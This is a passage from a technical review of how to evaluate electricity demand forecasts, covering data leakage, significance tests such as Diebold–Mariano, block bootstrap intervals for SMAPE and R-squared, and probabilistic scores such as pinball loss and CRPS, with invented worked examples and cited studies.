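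The price review criticises the common practice of testing on four weeks, one from each season, because researchers can pick weeks that suit their method. Even randomly chosen weeks may not represent their seasons or include rare events. The review recommends testing on at least a year of data, which is longer than the tests at the Delft university building (57 days) and in New England (165 days). Even a year contains only one Christmas and perhaps one severe cold spell.

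### Information the forecaster would not have had

Data leakage is the use of information that would not have been available when the forecast was due. It can happen by accident, and it makes forecasts look more accurate than they are. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it into training and test data. A centred three-hour average of demand at 11 a.m. includes demand at noon. Dividing every value by the highest value in the series can give the model information about the test period's peak.

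Leakage can also depend on when inputs become available. A model that uses the whole day's average demand as an input cannot run until midnight. If the people who need the forecast leave the office at 5 p.m., they will see it the next morning, so a "day-ahead" model has become a same-day model. Training one model on many series whose dates do not line up can also cause leakage, because one region's training data may include a lockdown that is still in the future for another region.

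Choosing a model's settings by their test score has the same effect. Doumèche and colleagues could train 160,000 versions of one model in under five minutes. They chose between versions on a validation period separate from the final test. If they had chosen by test score instead, the best version's score would have been partly due to luck.

Weather causes a form of leakage that is peculiar to energy. A study that feeds its model the measured temperature for tomorrow assumes a perfect weather forecast. If the model's own errors are unrelated to those of the weather forecast, then approximately

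RMSE with forecast weather = √[ (RMSE with measured weather)² + (k × temperature error)² ]

where k is how much the model's demand forecast changes per degree. The table compares two invented models when temperature forecasts have an RMSE of 1°C. Model X changes its forecast by 1 GW per degree and model Y by 0.5 GW. The seasonal naive forecast, which uses no weather data, has an RMSE of 2 GW.

| Model | RMSE, measured weather (GW) | RMSE, forecast weather (GW) | Skill, measured weather | Skill, forecast weather |
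|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Y | 1.20 | 1.30 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Testing with measured weather makes both models look too accurate. It also ranks them in the wrong order, because X relies more on temperature. Testing with archived weather forecasts issued before each forecast origin fixes both problems.

### Errors that come in runs

Forecast errors cluster in time. A cold front that arrives early makes the forecast too low for many hours in a row, and a forecast that doesn't account for a factory closure may be too high for weeks. A year of hourly data therefore contains much less evidence than 8,760 independent hours would.

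Suppose forecaster A's daily SMAPE averages 0.10 percentage points lower than B's over 365 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points. If the days were independent, the standard error of the average difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, would be 1.0/√365 = 0.052, so A's lead would be 1.9 standard errors. If the two forecasters were equally good, A would lead by at least this much only 2.8% of the time, which is below the usual 5% limit.

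But suppose the differences on consecutive days have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, which falls to 0.36 for days two apart, 0.22 for days three apart, and so on. The standard error is then

standard error = (s / √n) × √[ (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) ] = 0.052 × √(1.6 / 0.4) = 0.105

where s is the standard deviation and n the number of days. The lead is now less than one standard error, and it could easily be chance. The 365 days are worth about 365/4 = 91 independent ones.

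Treating hours as independent is worse still. The table adds that case, with a standard deviation of 2.0 for the hourly differences.

| Assumption | Standard error (points) | Lead in standard errors | Probability of such a lead by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,760 independent hours | 0.021 | 4.7 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 365 independent days | 0.052 | 1.9 | 2.8% |
| Days with a correlation of 0.6 | 0.105 | 0.96 | 17% |

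### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for comparing two forecasters in 1995. It works with the loss differential, which is the difference between the two forecasters' errors at the same time step. For daily data, the steps are:

1. Choose an error measure, ideally before seeing any results. Daily SMAPE works for SMAPE. For R-squared, use the daily mean squared error, which gives the same ranking.
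2. For each day t, calculate the loss differential dₜ, which is B's error minus A's, and take the mean over all n days, d̄.
3. Estimate the variance of that mean, V = (1/n) × [γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γ_K)]. Here γ₀ is the variance of the differentials, and γₖ is the covariance between differentials k days apart.
4. Calculate DM = d̄ / √V.
5. If the forecasters are equally accurate, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A value beyond ±1.96 would then occur only 5% of the time.

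With few days, this test finds differences too often. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997. It multiplies DM by

√[ (n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n ]

where h is the forecast horizon in steps, and compares the result with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. Suppose a test of forecasts seven days ahead covers 57 days and gives a DM of 2.10. The correction reduces this to 1.86, which is below the limit of 2.00. Over 365 days the corrected value would be 2.06, still above the limit of 1.97.

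The number of covariances, K, matters more in the example of A and B. The traditional choice is h − 1, because a perfect day-ahead forecaster's errors would be unrelated from one day to the next, but real forecasters are not perfect. With K = 0, the standard error in the example stays at 0.052, and with K = 7 it is 0.104. The formula in the price review uses the plain standard deviation, without covariances, so it would also put A's lead at 1.9 standard errors. An analyst should measure the correlation between days before choosing K.

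The price review recommends running the test in two ways. The first tests each hour of the day separately, which shows at which hours one forecaster is better. The second combines the errors from all 24 hours into one daily error and gives a single result.

The test assumes that the loss differential keeps the same mean, variance and autocorrelation throughout the test period. This assumption fails if, for example, A is better until an energy crisis and B is better after it. A plot of the running total of dₜ usually shows such a break. The result also applies only to the two sets of forecasts compared, so training the same methods with another seed or on another period might change it.

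A non-significant result does not prove that two forecasters are equally good, though it is often read that way. A's lead of 0.10 points has a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.31, so A could be slightly worse than B or a good deal better. With very large datasets, as Hewamalage and colleagues note, even tiny differences are statistically significant. A lead of 0.01 points can be real but too small to justify the cost of a new model.

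### When the better forecaster depends on the day

Two forecasters can tie on average although each is clearly better on some days. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White (2006) designed a test for this. It asks whether information available beforehand predicts the loss differential:

dₜ = φ₀ + φ₁ × xₜ₋₁ + error

Here xₜ₋₁ is something the operator knows the day before, such as yesterday's differential or the temperature forecast. If the forecasters are equally accurate under all conditions that x describes, both φ₀ and φ₁ are zero. Without the φ₁ term, the regression is a Diebold–Mariano test.

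Suppose B's absolute error is 0.3 GW smaller than A's on cold days and 0.3 GW larger on mild days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The average difference is zero, so a Diebold–Mariano test shows no difference in accuracy, but the regression on temperature shows the pattern. An operator who uses B on cold days and A on mild days gets an MAE 0.15 GW lower than either forecaster's.

The test assumes that the models train on a window of limited length, such as a rolling window, so an expanding window does not strictly meet this assumption. Analysts misuse the test when they try many candidates for x and report the one that gives a significant result, or when x includes a value unknown at the forecast origin, such as the measured temperature.

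### Comparing many forecasters

If a researcher compares 20 models with a baseline at the 5% level, and all 20 are exactly as good as the baseline, independent tests have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false discovery. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each model needs a p-value below 0.25%.

The model confidence set, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, avoids singling out a baseline:

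1. Start with all the forecasters.
2. Find the one whose average error is furthest above the group's average, measured in standard errors.
3. Use resampled data to estimate how large that gap would be if all the forecasters were equally good.
4. If the real gap is too large to be chance, remove that forecaster and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

If the test is long enough, the remaining set has a stated probability, such as 95%, of containing the best forecaster. Like the Diebold–Mariano test, the method needs loss differentials whose behaviour is stable over time. The main misuse is to conclude that all the forecasters in the set are equally good. A short, noisy test removes few forecasters, so a large set may only mean that there was too little data. The probability covers only the forecasters that were entered, and it no longer holds if a researcher tried 200 versions on the test data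 and entered the best one.

For benchmarks with many series, Hewamalage and colleagues describe tests that compare methods by their average rank. They caution that adding poor methods to the comparison can hide a real difference between the better ones.

Intervals can also be adjusted for comparing several scores. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) recommends bands that contain all the true skill scores at once with a stated probability. A 90% interval for a single score extends 1.64 standard errors on each side, while a 90% Bonferroni band for ten scores extends 2.58. The paper applies such bands to temperature forecasts for Europe at 31 horizons. The best AI-based method was significantly more accurate than the traditional physics-based system up to about 100 hours ahead, and the traditional system was more accurate beyond about 150 hours.

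### A block bootstrap for SMAPE and R-squared

A bootstrap estimates how much a score could vary by recalculating it on many artificial test sets, which it draws at random from the real one. Drawing single hours would break up the runs of errors and make the uncertainty look too small. A block bootstrap draws whole stretches of time. Weeks are convenient for energy demand because they keep working days and weekends in proportion:

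1. Divide the test period into weeks.
2. Draw as many weeks as the test period contains, with replacement, so that some weeks appear several times and others not at all.
3. Use the same drawn weeks for every forecaster and for the baseline.
4. For SMAPE, average the terms of all the drawn hours. For R-squared, add up the squared errors of the drawn hours, recalculate the mean of their actuals and the squared deviations from it, and then take the ratio.
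5. Record each forecaster's score and its difference from the baseline.
6. Repeat 2,000 times or more. The range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded values is the interval.

A difficult week is usually difficult for all forecasters, so scoring them on the same weeks makes the difference between their scores less noisy. Suppose two SMAPEs each have a standard error of 0.15 points, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Their difference then has a standard error of √(2 × 0.15² × 0.1) = 0.067 points. A gap of 0.25 points would be clear evidence of a real difference, even though the two separate confidence intervals would overlap. Doumèche and colleagues also point out that waiting for two intervals to separate is too strict a test.

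Recalculating both parts of the ratio matters because weeks that are hard to forecast often also make demand vary more. The test set in the table has four weeks, with average demand of 34, 36, 38 and 48 GW and a standard deviation of 4 GW within each week. The mean squared error is 1 GW² in the first three weeks and 5 GW² in the cold fourth week.

| Weeks drawn | Mean squared error (GW²) | Variance of demand (GW²) | R-squared | R-squared if the variance stays at 45 |
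|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 45 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| 2, 3, 4, 4 | 3 | 46.75 | 0.936 | 0.933 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 18.75 | 0.947 | 0.978 |

Removing the cold week halves the squared error, but R-squared falls slightly because demand then varies much less. An analyst who still used the variance calculated with the cold week included would report a rise to 0.978.

The estimated standard error depends on the block length. Pohle and colleagues suggest a length of about three times the fourth root of the number of time steps, or 12 days for a year of daily scores. In the example of A and B, where the true standard error is 0.105, the estimate would average 0.052 with one-day blocks, 0.090 with one-week blocks, 0.097 with two-week blocks and 0.101 with four-week blocks. Two-week blocks are therefore a sensible default for a year of data, and it is worth checking whether longer ones change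 the conclusion.

Even good block bootstraps tend to give intervals that are slightly too narrow, especially with short tests and strongly correlated errors, as Pohle and colleagues found in simulations. A bootstrap also can't add events that the test period lacked, so if the test year had no heatwave, none of the resampled years will have one.

### A few days can dominate R-squared

In *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling*, Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021) studied many rivers and found substantial uncertainty in the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, the river-flow version of R-squared. The uncertainty is large because squared errors have heavy tails and a few data points can strongly influence the score. They object to studies that compare models without accounting for it.

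Suppose a forecaster's RMSE is 1 GW on 360 days of a year and 8 GW on five days with storms or unusual holidays. Those five days account for 320/680 = 47% of the squared error. If demand has a standard deviation of 6 GW, R-squared is 0.948. With no such days it would be 0.972, and with ten it would be 0.924. SMAPE is less sensitive to such days because it doesn't square the errors. If the average error is 2% on the 360 ordinary days and 16% on the other five, those five contribute 10% of the total.

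The French results show the effect in real demand. Doumèche and colleagues scored each forecaster over the whole winter of 2022–23, and again without holidays and the days next to them. The table gives each score with its standard deviation, estimated by block bootstrap. The Kalman and Viking methods keep adjusting a model as new data arrive.

| Forecaster | RMSE, all days (GW) | RMSE, without holidays (GW) | MAPE, all days |
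|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the previous day | 4.0 ± 0.2 | 4.0 ± 0.2 | 5.5 ± 0.3% |
| Viking | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 0.98 ± 0.04 | 1.8 ± 0.1% |
| Dynamic Kalman | 1.4 ± 0.1 | 1.10 ± 0.04 | 1.9 ± 0.1% |
| Combination of several forecasts | 1.4 ± 0.1 | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 1.8 ± 0.1% |
| Doumèche and colleagues' updated model | 1.14 ± 0.09 | 0.87 ± 0.04 | 1.5 ± 0.1% |

Removing the holidays cut the RMSE of the four better forecasters by between a fifth and a third, and roughly halved its uncertainty. Viking and Kalman also swapped ranks. Over all days, RMSE and MAPE rank those two in opposite order, but each gap is no larger than one standard deviation, so it may be due to chance.

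The real uncertainty is probably larger than the standard deviations in the table, because the bootstrap used blocks of only one day. Errors that last longer, such as a model overestimating demand for weeks while people were saving energy, would make those standard deviations too small.

A simple check, called a jackknife, is to leave out one week at a time and recalculate the score. *Bootstrap Analyses of Sampling Uncertainty in Goodness-of-Fit Statistics*, an R package that accompanies the river study, combines the jackknife with a bootstrap.

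### Intervals for R-squared

R-squared also has a formula for its standard error. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R^2*, derive one for predictions of new data. It combines the uncertainty of the mean squared error with that of the variance of the actuals, and allows for the correlation between the two. Their expression can be rearranged to

standard error of R-squared ≈ (1 − R-squared) × √(a² + b² − 2rab)

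where a and b are the relative standard errors of the mean squared error and the variance, and r is the correlation between the two estimates. If a is 20%, b is 10% and r is 0.5, the square root is 0.173. An R-squared of 0.97 for a national grid then has a standard error of 0.005, and an R-squared of 0.57 for a feeder has one of 0.074. The national figure looks far more precise, but the ratio of squared error to variance is equally uncertain in both cases, at about 17%.

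Hawinkel and colleagues applied their method to predicting traits of 62 rapeseed plants from the activity of 5,000 genes. For leaf width, R-squared was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.86. For seed count it was 0.42, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.82, so the model might have been nearly useless or very good. An ordinary bootstrap gave a narrower interval for seed count, 0.21 to 0.63, but in their simulations bootstrap intervals were sometimes too narrow.

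They also found that averaging R-squared values from small parts of the data gave a result that was much too low, so it is better to pool the squared errors and calculate R-squared once. Their method treats observations as independent, which is reasonable for plants but not for consecutive hours of demand. For demand, the block bootstrap can give a, b and r, or the whole interval directly.

### What recent benchmarks report

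Pohle and colleagues write that forecasting studies usually omit intervals for their scores. When they compared two economic models over 116 quarters, the more flexible one had a skill score of 1.8%, which suggests a small improvement. But the 90% interval ran from −14.4% to 18%, so the data were consistent with either a large improvement or a large deterioration. In another comparison of the same models, allowing for correlation over time roughly doubled the width of the intervals.

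Doumèche and colleagues also report an interval for a paired difference. In the test month of a 2021 load forecasting competition, their model's MAE was 9% lower than the winner's, and the lower end of the one-sided 90% interval was a 0.7% reduction. That implies a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points. A two-sided 95% interval for the reduction would run from about −4% to 22% and include zero, so one month was too short to settle which model was more accurate.

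*fev-bench* (2025), a general benchmark for forecasting models, gives 95% intervals for how often one model beats another and by how much. It computes them by randomly resampling whole forecasting tasks rather than time periods, using the same tasks for both models. The intervals therefore show whether a ranking would hold for a different selection of tasks, but not whether it would hold for another winter on a particular grid.

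*Heads, Not Backbones* (2026), a study of financial returns, resampled five test folds (separate parts of the data) 1,000 times. One model had an average skill of 6.42%, but its interval included zero because results varied widely between folds and seeds. Five folds are very few, since a bootstrap can combine them in only 126 ways. A demand benchmark with only a few test weeks has the same problem.

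### A row in a model table

The table shows how a paper could present the invented comparison of forecasters A and B, with B as the baseline. The intervals in brackets show how uncertain each score is. They are not prediction intervals, which show how uncertain tomorrow's demand is.

| Model | SMAPE (95% interval) | R-squared (95% interval) | Lead over B in SMAPE, paired (95% interval) | Test | Seeds |
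|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (baseline) | 2.60% (2.31 to 2.89) | 0.968 (0.957 to 0.979) | | 1 January to 31 December 2025, 365 daily origins at noon, archived weather forecasts | None, training is not random |
| A | 2.50% (2.21 to 2.79) | 0.970 (0.960 to 0.980) | 0.10 points (−0.11 to 0.31) | Same | 5, with SMAPE from 2.44% to 2.56% |

A note below the table should give the SMAPE formula, the block length, the number of resamples and how often each model was retrained. Model A's scores are averages over its five seeds. Averaging the five networks' forecasts instead would create a new model, usually a more accurate one, which would need its own row.

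More seeds would hardly narrow the interval for A's lead. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.05 points, the uncertainty with five seeds is 0.05/√5 = 0.022 points. Combining this with the 0.105 points from the choice of days gives √(0.105² + 0.022²) = 0.107. A second test year would reduce the 0.105 to about 0.074 and add another winter.

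## How should a forecast's own uncertainty be scored and reported?

The interval around a SMAPE or R-squared shows how much the score might change in another test period. Neither score measures the uncertainty in tomorrow's demand, because both compare each actual value with a single forecast value. Ten years of test data instead of one would shrink the interval around model A's SMAPE to about a third of its width, but tomorrow evening's demand would be just as hard to forecast.

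### Error quantiles by hour and horizon

A single average error is a poor guide to tomorrow's uncertainty, because errors depend on the hour, the season, the temperature and the horizon. On the 200 German feeders, Kaas and colleagues found high errors at noon and low ones at night. Demand also responds unevenly to temperature. Ziel and Liu (2016), in *Lasso Estimation for GEFCom2014 Probabilistic Electric Load Forecasting*, plot load falling as cold days get milder and rising again on hot days, with turning points around 10°C and 16°C. A one-degree error in the temperature forecast therefore reduces the load forecast's accuracy much more on a frosty day than on a mild one.

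The simplest remedy is a table of past errors, grouped by hour and horizon. The table below is for an invented national grid whose MAE over all hours of the next day is 0.8 GW. A positive error means demand was higher than forecast.

| Forecast for | MAE (GW) | Mean signed error (GW) | 5% of errors are below (GW) | 95% of errors are below (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. tomorrow | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
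| Noon tomorrow | 1.1 | −0.3 | −3.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 p.m. tomorrow | 1.1 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 2.9 |
| 6 p.m. in three days | 1.8 | 0.6 | −2.8 | 4.6 |
| 6 p.m. in seven days | 2.7 | 0.7 | −4.5 | 6.8 |

The average error of 0.8 GW is more than twice the typical error at 4 a.m. and understates the error at 6 p.m. The signed errors show that evening forecasts are usually too low, which the forecaster can correct. The last two columns give a range around any forecast. If the forecast for 6 p.m. tomorrow is 50 GW, 90% of past errors would put demand between 48.4 and 52.9 GW.

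The errors must come from forecasts of new data, since errors on the fitting data are usually too small. Each group must also contain enough errors. One year gives 365 errors for each hour of the day, so only about 18 fall below the 5th percentile. Splitting by season as well leaves only four or five per group, so pooling neighbouring hours is safer.

### Coverage and width

Demand should fall below a 5% quantile forecast only 5% of the time. The range from that forecast to the 95% quantile forecast is a 90% prediction interval, and its coverage is the share of actual demand values that fall inside it. If an operator's 90% intervals contain demand on only 70% of evenings, the forecaster is overconfident.

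Good coverage is necessary but easy to achieve without skill. A forecaster who predicts "between 0 and 1,000 GW" on nine days out of ten, and a range too narrow to contain the actual demand on the tenth, has 90% coverage. Evaluators therefore also report the average width of the intervals, and prefer the narrower of two sets with similar coverage. Narrower intervals often have lower coverage. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) compares ways of combining several candidate intervals, using data that include the demand of 153 industrial firms in Ordos, China. Selecting among the candidates generally gave the narrowest intervals but lowered coverage, while averaging them raised both coverage and width.

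Coverage can also hide errors that all lie on one side. If demand exceeds the upper end of a 90% interval on 10% of evenings and never falls below the lower end, coverage is exactly 90%, but the operator runs short twice as often as planned. *Adaptive Multi-task Learning for Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (Zaballa, Álvarez and Mazuelas, 2025) avoids this by comparing the share of actuals below each quantile with that quantile's level.

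### The pinball loss

The pinball loss scores a single quantile forecast. For a quantile at level q with forecast f, it is

pinball loss = q × (y − f) if the actual y is at or above f

pinball loss = (1 − q) × (f − y) if y is below f

Suppose a forecaster gives 50 GW as the 90% quantile. The loss is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 GW if demand turns out to be 54 GW, and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 GW if it turns out to be 46 GW. The loss is nine times as large when demand is above 50 GW as when it is equally far below, because the forecaster said that demand would probably stay below 50 GW.

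These weights make the true quantile the best forecast. Raising f by a small amount d lowers the loss by q × d when demand is above f and raises it by (1 − q) × d when demand is below. These effects balance on average when the probability that demand is below f is q. At q = 50%, the loss is half the absolute error.

The Winkler score applies the same idea to a whole interval. For a 90% interval, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which actual demand falls outside. The interval from 48.4 to 52.9 GW scores 4.5 if demand falls inside it and 4.5 + 20 × 1.1 = 26.5 if demand is 54 GW. This score always equals 20 times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends, so reporting both for the same interval gives the same ranking of models twice.

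Forecasters cannot be ranked fairly on some summaries of a distribution alone. For example, an operator might want to know the average demand in the worst 5% of cases, but Gneiting proved that no scoring function makes that average the best forecast in general.

### Scoring the whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines all the quantiles:

CRPS = 2 × the average pinball loss over every level q from 0 to 100%

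The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is in units of demand, and lower is better. For a forecast that gives a single value and no uncertainty, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so point forecasts and full distributions can be compared on the same scale.

In the next table, demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 50 GW and a standard deviation of 3 GW. Four forecasters all centre their forecasts on 50 GW but state different amounts of uncertainty.

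| Stated standard deviation (GW) | Width of 90% interval (GW) | Coverage | Expected Winkler score (GW) | Expected CRPS (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, a single value | | | | 2.39 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 42% | 25.3 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 90% | 12.4 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 99.9% | 19.8 | 1.97 |

All four forecasters have a SMAPE of 4.8% and the same R-squared because their point forecasts are identical. Their CRPS and Winkler scores differ, and both are lowest for the forecaster who states the true uncertainty.

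Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. The car charger that is off with a probability of 60% and otherwise uses 3.5 kWh shows the contrast with SMAPE, whose lowest expected value went to a forecast of zero. If a forecaster states a probability p that the charger is off, the expected CRPS is

3.5 × [0.6 × (1 − p)² + 0.4 × p²]

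The expected score is 1.40 kWh if the forecast gives a 100% probability of no use (the same as forecasting zero), 0.98 kWh if it gives 80%, and 0.84 kWh if it gives the honest 60%. No other probability gives a score below 0.84 kWh. With SMAPE, the forecaster has to hide the 40% chance of use to get the best score.

De Vilmarest and colleagues point out that the pinball loss shrinks to zero at the extreme quantile levels, so the CRPS barely reflects errors in the far tails. The CRPS also scores each hour separately, so it still penalizes a mistimed peak twice, once at the hour the forecast predicted and once at the hour the peak occurred.

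### When errors cost more in one direction

Pinball loss also connects a forecast with the cost of acting on it. Suppose each GW of demand that a supplier failed to buy costs three times as much as each GW bought needlessly. The total cost is then proportional to the pinball loss at 75%, so the best single number to act on is the 75% quantile. In general,

best quantile = cost of being too low / (cost of being too low + cost of being too high)

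If tomorrow's demand is normal with a mean of 40 GW and a standard deviation of 1 GW, the supplier should buy 40.67 GW, which lowers the expected cost by 20% compared with buying 40 GW. But using 40.67 GW as the forecast raises the RMSE from 1.00 to 1.21 GW, so the more profitable forecast would have a lower R-squared. It makes sense for the forecaster to publish several quantiles and for each user to pick the one that fits their costs.

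Costs in power systems are far more lopsided than three to one. According to de Vilmarest and colleagues, Great Britain sizes its reserves to be sufficient in all but 4 hours a year, or about 99.95% of the time. If costs were proportional to the size of the error, that choice would imply that a megawatt of shortage costs about 2,200 times as much as a megawatt of idle reserve.

Such an extreme quantile is hard to check. If the true rate were 8 hours of shortage a year instead of 4, about one year in ten would still have 4 or fewer, even if the hours were independent. Shortages cluster in cold spells, which weakens the check further.

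### Competition and network results

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 (GEFCom2014) made the pinball loss familiar in energy forecasting. Its four tracks, on load, price, wind and solar power, attracted 581 participants from 61 countries (Hong, Pinson and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic energy forecasting*). Entrants in the load track had to forecast 99 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for every hour of the following month. *A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression* (Haben and Giasemidis, 2016) describes one of the winning entries. Haben and Giasemidis rescored their methods on seven of the monthly tasks, and the best had an average pinball loss of 8.61, against 15.28 for the organisers' benchmark. In the final ranking, which gave later tasks more weight, they improved on the benchmark by 48.5% and the top-ranked team by 50.8%.

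These improvements look larger than they are because the benchmark used the previous year's load for all 99 quantiles and so included no estimate of uncertainty. If its errors were normal and centred on zero, adding the right error quantiles to the same values would have cut its loss by 29% without improving the underlying demand forecast. Ziel and Liu also compared their new model on the same data with two stronger benchmarks, regression models based on Liu's entry, which had finished in the top eight. The new model outperformed both.

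Load on low-voltage networks is harder to forecast. Gilbert, Browell and Stephen (2022), in *Probabilistic load forecasting for the low voltage network*, built a hypothetical network from 742 London smart meters, with 16 to 45 homes on each feeder. They forecast a full distribution for every half-hour of the next day. They then forecast the size and timing of the daily peak separately, and mixed the distribution of peak size into each half-hour's forecast, weighted by the probability that the peak would fall in that half-hour. The table gives the average CRPS.

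| Network level | All half-hours, ordinary forecast | All half-hours, peak forecast mixed in | Daily peaks, ordinary forecast | Daily peaks, peak forecast mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary substation | 6.32 | 6.31 | 8.80 | 8.30 |
| Secondary substation | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.09 | 2.81 |
| Feeder | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.53 | 1.40 |
| Household | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The mixture improved the score at daily peaks by 6% to 9%. Scoring peaks picked out afterwards favours forecasters who exaggerate, but the score over all half-hours did not get worse, so exaggeration is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Gilbert and colleagues probably underestimated the uncertainty of their results because they resampled single time steps instead of blocks.

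### Intervals that stop working

Past errors indicate future ones only while conditions stay similar. De Vilmarest and colleagues fitted a model of British regional net load on data up to 2018. Its normalised CRPS was 0.231 in 2019 and 0.454 in 2021, after the pandemic had changed demand. A version that kept updating both its central forecast and its quantiles scored 0.202 and 0.209 in those years.

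Electricity demand can change faster at a data centre than across a region. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the measured power of a cluster of 448 graphics processors. The average number in use rose from about 250 to 350 in mid-May 2021, so most of the training data came from the quieter period, while all the test data, from August and September, came from the busier one. The table shows forecasts up to 24 hours ahead. Coverage is for 90% intervals, and the "worst state" is the one with the lowest coverage among four workload states.

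| Forecaster | MAE (kW) | Coverage | Coverage in worst state | CRPS (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value plus past error quantiles | 2.80 | 85.7% | 50.7% | 1.61 |
| Decision trees | 2.84 | 63.4% | 57.3% | 1.75 |
| Decision trees, recalibrated | 2.85 | 87.3% | 82.2% | 1.55 |
| Neural network | 2.74 | 87.6% | 84.3% | 1.46 |
| Neural network, recalibrated | 2.84 | 87.8% | 83.1% | 1.54 |

The first row is close to the simple error table described earlier. Its overall coverage is respectable, but its intervals missed about half of the actual values in one workload state because their width never adapts to current conditions.

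Recalibration works as follows:

1. Collect the errors of each quantile forecast over the past 14 days, using only hours whose actuals are already known.
2. Keep the errors from times when the cluster was in the same workload state as now, if there are enough of them.
3. For the quantile at level q, find the q-quantile of those errors.
4. Add it to the new forecast of that quantile.

Recalibration raised the coverage of the decision trees from 63.4% to 87.3%, but their MAE barely changed. Reporting only point scores would have hidden both the poor coverage and its improvement. The neural network, which took the previous 24 hours as input, had already adapted, and recalibrating it only widened its intervals and worsened its CRPS.

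Sizing a reserve that has to last all day requires knowing how forecast errors in different hours move together, as well as good intervals for each hour. Yao and colleagues set a reserve to cover the worst hour of the next 24, with a target of running short on 10% of occasions. When they simulated each hour independently, the simulated load fluctuated far more than real load does, and the reserve was 9.43 kW and ran short only 3.3% of the time. When they made the simulated hours rise and fall together as past errors had, the reserve fell to 7.59 kW, it ran short 7.6% of the time, and the total cost was 10.6% lower.

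### Explaining intervals to managers

The usual objection to reporting a forecast's uncertainty is that managers want one number and find intervals hard to interpret. This objection is partly valid. Gneiting lists decisions, market rules, reporting requirements and tradition among the reasons people need single values, and few executives would understand a CRPS of 1.46 kW.

Kaas and colleagues cite the view that quantiles and intervals are easier to communicate than full distributions. They also score the decision instead of the forecast, using an F1 score for overload warnings. This score is a single percentage intended for network companies' management and steering boards, but they tested models, not managers, so it remains open whether it leads to better decisions. Yao and colleagues express the result as a reserve, a shortfall rate and a cost, which a manager can compare with a budget.

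Uncertainty is also easier to understand as a count. "The 90% interval is 48.4 to 52.9 GW" can be written as "we expect demand above 52.9 GW on about one evening in 20, and last year it happened on 21 evenings out of 365". The second half lets readers check coverage without statistical training. If a manager still has to sign off a single figure, forecasters can give the 75% quantile, or whichever one matches the costs, and label it as the amount to buy, not the expected demand.
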